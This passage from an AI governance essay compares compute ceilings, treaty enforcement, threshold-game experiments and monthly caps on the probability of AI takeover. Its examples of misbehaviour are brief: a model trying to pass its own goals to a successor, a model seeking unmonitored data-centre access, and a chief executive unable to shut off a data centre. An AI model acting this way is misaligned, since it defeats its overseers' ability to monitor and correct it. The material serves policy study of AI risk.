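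Aguirre would also cap a system's speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. Fifty thousand H100s running at their peak would reach that limit. At that speed, a model with 400 billion active parameters could generate about 125 million tokens a second, enough for 2.5 million copies to each write 50 tokens a second. The limit applies to connected models that work as one system, so it would restrict a very large team of cooperating agents but not the same number of unrelated chatbots.

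Aguirre intends these ceilings to stop a runaway advance to superintelligence, but he accepts that a compute limit, unless quite low, probably wouldn't prevent systems powerful enough to disrupt society. The plan therefore adds tiered licensing, and strict legal liability for systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
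| Ceiling on training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^27 FLOP |
| Supervision or reporting starts at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Limit on use | Bans systems above the ceiling | Leaves existing models in use | 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Who can lower the ceiling | A yearly conference, later an agency | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | An international agency |

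### Lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve

All three proposals predict that the ceiling will become too loose. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP three years earlier, when Miotti proposed the 10^24 figure. That is more than half the compute used to train Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023.

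If governments cut the ceiling by two-thirds a year to keep pace, it would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 after 4.2 years, and sixteen H100s could then reach the forbidden capability in a week. After a few more years, inspectors would need to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

They would therefore ban research that improves algorithms. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady threefold gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as almost two years of ordinary progress would. They also worry that approaches other than today's neural networks might need far fewer chips. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.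 Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of banned research.

The research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a few people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a small model. But without the ban, the ceiling would need constant cuts as algorithms improved, and the draft makes cuts hard to approve. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the cut, and a country that had secretly found a better method would have a good reason to veto it. If the ceiling instead fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to suspend the reduction, neither could block it alone.

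Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would let the international agency, with the signatories' agreement, lower the ceiling when algorithms improve or raise it if developers can offer something close to a proof of safety. Miotti's treaty would require governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, but it doesn't specify how much they should lower it.

### Splitting runs, hiding chips and holding power

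If regulators counted each training run separately, a company could stay under a ceiling by splitting its work, for example by training one model to 10^24 FLOP in a hundred successive runs of 10^22. Regulators therefore have to add up all of a model's runs. Aguirre goes further and counts every computation that contributed to the model. The distilled 20-billion-parameter model described earlier comes to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP under the European Commission's guidelines and about 1.01 × 10^26 under Aguirre's method, which includes its parent's training. This closes a large loophole, but inspectors would have to know where the training text came from.

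Developers could also spread one run over many small clusters. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single data centre. This is difficult because ordinary internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre. The draft agreement treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it limits the memory and connection speed of unmonitored sets of chips.

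Hidden chips threaten a low ceiling more than a high one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The same chips would need 32 years to pass Aguirre's 10^27, and 10,000 would need more than three years. A high ceiling is therefore much harder to break in secret, but it leaves less room between the largest legal model and a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving so many chips in existence shortens the warning if a country openly breaks the agreement. Destroying the chips and their factories could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but they judge the political sacrifice too great.

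If anyone openly violates the agreement, countries respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and may then escalate to disrupting the violator's project. That threat has to be believable, and the mutual threats in Plan A had the same difficulty.

Another objection is that a system strong enough to enforce a ceiling gives a few governments a great deal of power. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs the agreement, and each would have a veto. Governments would track researchers and inspect private training data. Scher and colleagues concede that a state could abuse these powers, but they expect the alternative to be worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This assumes that superintelligence would arrive soon without an agreement and that someone would be able to control it. Readers who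 doubt either assumption have less reason to accept the surveillance. Aguirre tries to limit the intrusion by relying on a few chip companies and on hardware that reports how much it computes without revealing data or models, but still expects protests about privacy.

### Why one defector matters more for a threshold

Economists have terms for the difference between sharing out emissions and holding everyone below a ceiling. A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), Hirshleifer pointed out that economists usually assumed the amount of a public good to be the sum of everyone's contributions. It can also be the smallest contribution, which Hirshleifer called the weakest-link rule, or the largest, the best-shot rule. Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applies the same distinction to countries.

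Cutting emissions follows the sum rule, meaning that the result depends on the total across all countries. If ten countries emit 4.2 Gt a year each and one doubles its emissions, the total rises by 10 percent, and the other nine can cancel the increase by cutting about 11 percent each.

A city wall follows the weakest-link rule, since attackers will come over the lowest stretch. Eradicating smallpox was similar, because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. Deflecting an asteroid follows the best-shot rule. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an article from Resources, argues that a single country would have enough reason to do it alone, so the world wouldn't need a treaty.

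Staying below an AI danger threshold is a weakest-link problem. If the threshold lies at capability T and developer i has reached F_i, the world's margin of safety is

T − max F_i = min (T − F_i)

The most advanced developer sets the frontier, so the margin below the threshold is the smallest of the developers' separate margins. If the threshold is 5, nine countries stop at 4, and the tenth goes on to 6, the frontier would stay at 6 even if the nine destroyed every AI system they own.

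An agreement that fails if any one country breaks it becomes more fragile as more countries have to comply. If ten countries each have an independent 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 60 percent. With three countries it is 86 percent. This explains why the draft agreement would let only its members own or operate AI chips in large numbers. A country without chips can't exceed the limit, even if it rejects the treaty.

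Safety research is closer to deflecting the asteroid, because if one laboratory found and published a reliable method for making AI systems safe, everyone could use it. Spending a lot on research doesn't excuse a country from restraint, though, because someone may cross the threshold before the method is found.

### Games with a known and an unknown threshold

In theory, a shared threshold can make cooperation easier. A country that knows exactly where disaster begins, and trusts the others to stop short of it, would only hurt itself by crossing it. Economists have tested this by having groups of people play games for real money.

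The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an influential version in 2008. In each group, six students received €40 each and had ten rounds to put money into a common account. If the group collected less than €120, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the chance of that loss was 90 percent, but groups generally failed when it was 50 percent or less.

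In that game the target was known and the punishment uncertain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared uncertainty about the target with uncertainty about the punishment, and let players communicate through non-binding proposals and pledges. In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player had €31, of which €11 could buy up to 20 chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

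When players know the threshold, they end up with more money if they cooperate. If everyone buys 15 chips, each player spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends up with €32.50. If one player buys only 10, that player saves €5 but causes the €15 loss, and ends up with €22.25. If nobody buys any, each player ends up with €16.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player gains by leaving the purchase to someone else.

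The students behaved much as expected from these calculations. When they knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. When they didn't know the threshold, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of it. Groups for which only the threshold was uncertain pledged about 158 chips on average and bought 77.

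Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the threshold was. The buyer of a €1 chip gets €0.05 back, so an extra chip is worth buying if it reduces the buyer's expected loss by more than €0.95. With €15 at stake, the range of possible thresholds must be narrower than 15.8 chips for this to hold.

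| Threshold | What an extra chip returns to its buyer | Groups of ten players that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Avoids the whole loss | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance |

Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 145–155 to 140–160, as the theory predicted. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably report the same groups for those two cases.

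Nobody can confidently give even a range for AI's danger threshold. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a working paper on an earlier experiment, found that uncertainty hurt coordination most when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. On this evidence, an agreement that relies on fear of an unknown threshold would probably fail.

Better information might help if it arrives in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran Milinski's game with 240 people in Perth, Australia. Players lost 90 percent of their remaining money if their group missed the target. When the target was exactly $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, three of ten collected $120. Other groups started with that same range and received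 a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 barely helped, with four of ten groups collecting $120. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised that to seven, although with so few groups the improvement over no warning could be chance. Only two of those ten groups collected $132, or $22 per player, which was enough to guarantee they met the target.

AI tests would struggle to give a warning that precise, because they can miss hidden abilities and the threshold may shift as safeguards change. Governments could agree on an exact legal ceiling, but passing it slightly wouldn't cause a disaster, so countries would lack the fear that held the successful groups together. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries replace that fear with penalties they impose themselves. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted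 trade with countries that didn't join. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a fine of more than €0.80 for each missing chip would make buying worthwhile. Cutting a country off from AI chips could work the same way, as long as the country lost more than it hoped to gain by staying outside the agreement.

### What students playing for small sums can show

The experiments are good evidence that the threshold, rather than differences between the players, caused the difference in behaviour, because the instructions and payments were otherwise the same. The results are a weak guide to how often governments would cooperate, since governments have years to negotiate and inspect, and their leaders answer to voters and rivals.

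The small sums matter because, in Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, the uncertainty that players can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. With €95 at stake instead of €15, buying chips would be worthwhile even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, provided that the others bought theirs. Human extinction would be a vastly larger loss, so under the same theory, cooperation on AI could be possible despite great uncertainty. Governments would have to believe in the danger, though, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough.

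Cooperation is also easier in the games than it would be under a ceiling on AI, because players pool their chips and a generous member can make up for a stingy one, as with emissions. With a known threshold, 98 percent of the students in 2012 bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. If a group could succeed only when all ten members kept their pledges, and each had a 98 percent chance of doing so, 82 percent of groups would succeed.

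Every player in these games also wants the same outcome, and the most anyone can gain by cheating is a few euros. A government that secretly exceeded an AI limit might hope to gain a decisive advantage over the others. An experiment closer to that situation would give each player a chance to win the whole group's money by exceeding the limit first.

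## Limiting the probability of catastrophe directly

The students in those games had to stay on the safe side of a threshold they couldn't locate. Governments could instead limit the probability that anyone crosses such a threshold, by deciding how much risk companies may take and having experts estimate how much each one is taking.

The quantity to count would then be the cumulative hazard, H, which is the sum of the hazard from all sources over time. If in one month a company's unreleased system has a hazard of 0.004, misuse of its public model adds 0.001, and a rival's training run adds 0.005, the month's total is 0.010. Ten such months give H = 0.1, or a 9.5 percent probability of catastrophe. By definition, a unit of H counts the same whoever adds it and whenever they do, which is not true of compute, chips or capability. However, it is difficult to estimate how much each company adds.

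Some risks are also hard to assign to one company. Suppose two companies offer models that would give terrorists the same help, and either model alone would add 0.01 a month. If assessors measure what each company adds when the other's model is already available, they get zero for both, although the total is 0.01. If they assess each company as if the other didn't exist, the sum is 0.02.

### A monthly ceiling for each company

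In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, proposed a risk limit for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

The proposal gives the government four options. It could stop all work on more capable models for a time. It could make companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research, most of which they would have to publish. It could let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Or it could cap the probability of catastrophe directly. The AI Futures Project considers the cap the best option if a government does it well, but also the one that would take longest to prepare and suffer most from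 incompetence or abuse.

Under the cap, several independent assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period, because nobody could correct the rules after a catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, and require that average to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

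A company close to the risk limit could slow down or make its work safer. For example, it might choose methods that are ten times less efficient but easier to check, or withdraw a model that it caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. Neither step would count under a rule about compute. Fixed compute shares also provide most of their extra time early, while a risk limit slows companies most when their systems are most dangerous.

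### Checking the 1 percent

The 1 percent figure comes from the same example as the starting figures in Gan's model, which are 18 months of full-speed development and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The example has three leading companies, and its assessors think the cap could lower the takeover risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

A 40 percent probability corresponds to H = −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Three companies that each add 0.01 a month would together add 0.03 a month and reach 0.51 after about 17 months.

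That is roughly how long development takes at full speed, but the cap is meant to slow it down. If development took 30 months, each company would have to average about 0.57 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent. At 1 percent a month, the total would be 59 percent. The AI Futures Project calls its figure rough and doesn't show how it was calculated. The attached footnote is about when to count a takeover as irreversible. An early sign might be that a chief executive can't switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one that more than a billion people are dead.

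The 1 percent is also an average. The AI Futures Project would set the monthly maximum above 1 percent, because the early months would probably be less dangerous than the later ones. A company that used its full allowance every month would therefore take more risk than the example assumes.

A monthly ceiling limits the rate at which risk accumulates, much as a cap on yearly emissions limits the rate of emissions, while a budget would limit the total. If governments accepted a total risk of 10 percent, the cumulative hazard H could rise by 0.105, and three companies each running a risk of 1 percent a month would use that up in three and a half months.

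The 40 percent also differs from a temperature limit because it is the AI Futures Project's guess at what the United States could achieve alone, assuming that China does too little. The United States would tighten its limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. The total therefore reflects what competition allows, and nobody has argued that a 40 percent risk is acceptable.

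### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

A strict ceiling could delay American companies so much that a rival overtakes them. Gan therefore models a government that promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no capability level by more than a year. That is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. The one-year limit applies to every level because a rival could also overtake American companies before they reach the last one.

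The model has two stocks, capability and the safety knowledge S described earlier. Adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard. A carbon budget has no equivalent of S, which would be something like research today that reduced the warming from every tonne emitted afterwards.

Both stocks need the same chips, which the lab divides among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research has diminishing returns, so if the lab moved all its chips to safety, it would use 20 times the usual share but learn only 2.7 times as fast.

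The government has to write its rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan assumes the rate of 8.3 percent a month mentioned earlier and calculates how far below it the true productivity could be before the government has to break one of its promises.

In the example, the last model of the period would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month if the lab had learned nothing about safety. At that rate, a catastrophe would occur after 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so the lab needs S to reach ln 57, or 4.05, which means halving the hazard 5.8 times. With every chip on safety research, S rises by 0.236 a month at the assumed rate, so the lab needs at least 4.05 / 0.236, or 17.2 months. This is close to the earlier figure of 17 months only by coincidence.

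Eighteen months at full speed plus a year of delay leaves 30 months, which is enough time for the research, since it takes 17.2 months at the assumed rate. If its true productivity were below 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of that rate, no policy could keep both promises.

Keeping them takes more than that, because a lab that puts all its compute into safety never develops anything. In Gan's solution, the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then replays the full-speed path as described earlier. The replay leaves seven eighths of the lab's compute free, which also goes to safety. The lab must also offset the step hazard, which doubles the hazard at the end. This policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

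At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years and all of the value over two. Good evidence that safety research is at least as productive as assumed would let the government choose a policy with 7.5 months of initial research, which would also leave a risk of 8 percent but reduce customers' five-year loss to 4.1 percent.

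The ceiling alone doesn't guarantee a risk as low as 8 percent. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would give a cumulative hazard of H = 1.48 and a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than full-speed development without a rule. The policy's risk is lower because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. Gan points out that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly.

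Without the deadline, a ceiling could cause very long delays. In Gan's simulations, it delays development by up to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Fixed compute shares instead make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, shares that delayed the end of development by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, since labs would spend longer with dangerous systems.

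### Where the numbers come from

None of the main inputs is a measurement.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability with the risk cap | About 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Leading companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's assumption |
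| Delay the United States can afford | About 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth in a lab's compute | Fourfold a year | Gan's illustration |
| Usual share of compute for safety | 5% | Gan's illustration |
| Hazard removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Gan's fit to the 40% |
| Ceiling | 0.0492 a month | Gan's choice, so that a lab obeying it uses the whole 12 months |

The second row matters a great deal if the ceiling stays fixed. If the probability at full speed were 10 percent, and the ceiling and the productivity of safety research stayed the same, the final hazard would be only about four times the ceiling, and the minimum research time would fall from 17.2 months to about six. Gan instead lowers the ceiling along with the danger, which leaves the required productivity unchanged.

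The results also assume that lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, Gan's policy would require safety research to be more productive than assumed. A later pause might then make more sense, because researchers would be studying models closer to the dangerous ones. In one version, where safety research also becomes three times as productive over the period, the best time to start a 12-month pause is after about nine months. But a pause can't keep the hazard below the ceiling if it starts after the hazard has passed it.

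The model also stops counting when AI outperforms the top experts. Any hazard after that would need its own share of a total budget.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and rocket launches

Other industries have set numerical limits on risk for decades. In the best-known example, a failure that would prevent an American airliner from flying and landing safely may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

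That figure is a share of a larger budget. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, aircraft had about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. About a tenth related to aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours, and the target for all systems together became fewer than one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one gets a hundredth of the target, or one per billion hours.

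Aviation combines its numerical probability limit with planning for failures. *AC 25.1309-1A*, guidance the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 1988, tells designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and to make sure the aircraft can still land safely. The AI Futures Project similarly expects companies to need plans for specific failures, such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected or a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the data centre.

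Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed limits in several industries before recommending how AI companies should use them.

| Activity | Danger | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| American airliners | A failure that prevents a safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
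| American rocket launches | Debris, toxic gas and blast combined | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI Futures Project's example | Irreversible AI takeover | 1 in 100 per company per month |

The rocket limit began as three limits of 30 in a million, one for each danger. American regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, so a launch company can now accept a little more danger from debris if it reduces the danger from toxic gas. An AI budget could combine misuse and loss of control in the same way, although the AI Futures Project's example covers only takeover.

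The AI figure is far higher than the others, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk a month would create a 30 percent chance of takeover within a year. If a takeover killed everyone, each person's risk of death would be about 3,000 times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable.

But the older limits don't provide an obvious number to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators compare a risk with everyday dangers that people accept, and others compare it with the risk from a competing technology, as American nuclear regulators did with coal, but most seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a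 proper comparison of harms and benefits, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

*Risk Contracts*, a 2016 forum post, may be the oldest version of this idea to make the comparison with carbon explicit. It proposes giving everyone a small allowance of probability of destroying the world, which they could spend or sell as companies do with CO2 permits. It suggests 10^−15 for each person then alive, or about seven in a million for the whole world.

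One commenter replied that CO2 suits a budget because it is easy to measure and its effects are roughly linear, since each emitter is too small to change the effect of a tonne. The commenter thought perceived risk had neither property, and that nobody could measure a probability as small as one in a trillion, particularly when it depends on how an opponent will react to a threat.

The author answered that an upper bound on the risk is enough. If a developer knows what share of errors a checking program catches, it can calculate how many checks would bring the risk below its allowance, much as rocket engineers decide how many spare computers to carry. This works for failures that engineers can test repeatedly, but not for a model that might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, because there is no measured error rate to multiply.

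Going without a catastrophe does little to correct an estimate of the risk. If three companies each run a risk of 1 percent a month, the chance of no catastrophe in 17 months is 60 percent. If the true risk is a tenth of that, the chance is 95 percent. Someone who initially considered the two risks equally likely would, after 17 months without a catastrophe, still give the 1 percent risk a 39 percent chance of being the true one. Aviation regulators, by contrast, could set their target from accident rates and watch whether those rates fell.

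Errors in the hazard estimates carry through to the total probability of catastrophe. If assessors put the hazard at 1 percent a month and it is really 3 percent, the probability over 50 months is about 78 percent, not 40 percent.

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the strongest argument against risk limits. They note that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information. They would use a risk limit mainly to help choose capability thresholds. For example, a company would decide how large an increase in the chance of a biological attack is tolerable, work out the steps by which a model could contribute to one, and require stronger safeguards at the level of capability where the increase would become too large. Even then, they want the risk estimate to inform the decision without settling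 it.

This role is much weaker than the one the AI Futures Project gives its ceiling. It is also more realistic for now, because capability tests, despite their large errors, produce results that different people can compare. But capability thresholds can't be added up across companies, so a government would lose the total that made H attractive.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would monitor an AI system in use and update its risk estimates whenever the system behaves unexpectedly. The system's data, hardware and model would each have a limit on how much risk they could contribute. But they define risk as expected harm, so a certain loss of $1,000 counts the same as a one in a million chance of losing $1 billion. They also accept that behaviour alone can't show exactly which part caused the risk. The method should suit frequent, moderate harms better than a catastrophe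 without warning signs.

It can also be unclear whose risk it is. According to *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an online guide from the Delegation Risk Framework, carbon emitters are easy to identify, but AI risk might belong to the developer, the company that deploys a model or the person using it.

### Pressure on the assessors

A binding limit gives every company a reason to want low estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The average is 3.7 percent, and the company has to slow down. If it gets the assessor with the highest estimate replaced by one who estimates 1 percent, the average falls to 0.7 percent and the company can carry on, even though its models haven't changed.

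Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate the probability of each step of a harmful event, so that no one person controls the result. For a biological attack, the steps could be the idea, getting the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. But multiplying the estimates together also multiplies their errors. If each of five assessors guesses half the true probability, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value.

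A government could also abuse the system. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute rule applies equally to every company and that inspectors can check compliance. But a risk estimate is a judgement, so it would be hard to prove that officials had pressured assessors to punish a company they disliked or spare one they favoured.

Assessors also need access that a company can't withdraw. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one reader objected that the only working example of employee-level access, METR's at Anthropic, is voluntary, so a company could end it just when a finding would delay training. Another agreed and pointed to bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter. METR's published risk report, which the AI Futures Project cites as an existing assessment, contains no numerical estimates of risk, so assessors would need practice at making them as well as legal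 backing.

A third reader estimated that the United States would need four to six years to pass a law, set up an agency and write enforceable rules. The AI Futures Project's own forecasters expect AI to fully automate coding between 2027 and 2030. Others replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, but training people to judge the risks of AI development takes longer than writing a bill.

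### When a limit becomes an allowance

A company allowed to take a 1 percent risk may have no reason to take less. If slowing down costs money, it will run close to the limit even when it could cheaply reduce its risk to 0.2 percent. Many industries deal with this by setting two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Koessler and colleagues report criticism that the rule is vague and can make companies too cautious. Someone would also still have to decide what is reasonable for a danger as large as extinction.

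A more basic worry in the replies to *Risk Contracts* is that calculating a risk encourages people to take more of it. The example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models rated its risk as low. People reduce the risks in the model and take more of the ones it leaves out. The post's author thought any calculation was better than treating extinction risk as taboo, since people already take such risks without calculating them. Both points can hold if regulators use the estimate to reject dangerous projects but never as proof that a project is safe.

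The first commenter also thought that a risk budget should refill. A driver who gets home safely has lost nothing by taking the risk, whereas a tonne of CO2 keeps warming the planet after its release. On this view, risks already survived add to H but do no lasting harm, so people should judge each new risk by its own harms and benefits. The commenter added that subtracting probabilities from a budget gives absurd results. Seven rounds of Russian roulette, at one in six each, would use 117 percent of a budget, although the chance of dying is 72 percent.

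Counting in H solves the arithmetic problem. Each round adds −ln(5/6), or 0.182, and seven add 1.28, which corresponds to a 72 percent chance. The refilling argument is harder to answer. A government that reset the budget after every safe year would have a yearly limit but no total, and at 10 percent a year the chance of catastrophe passes 50 percent in the seventh year. But if the next step is worth its risk, the danger of earlier steps is not by itself a reason to refuse it. The case for a fixed total is that companies keep the profits from a step while everyone shares the danger, so companies will tend to judge further steps worthwhile. The post's author made a similar point about people who can't coordinate, each of whom might accept a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the world for a large personal gain. If 100 of them did, the combined chance would be 9.5 percent.
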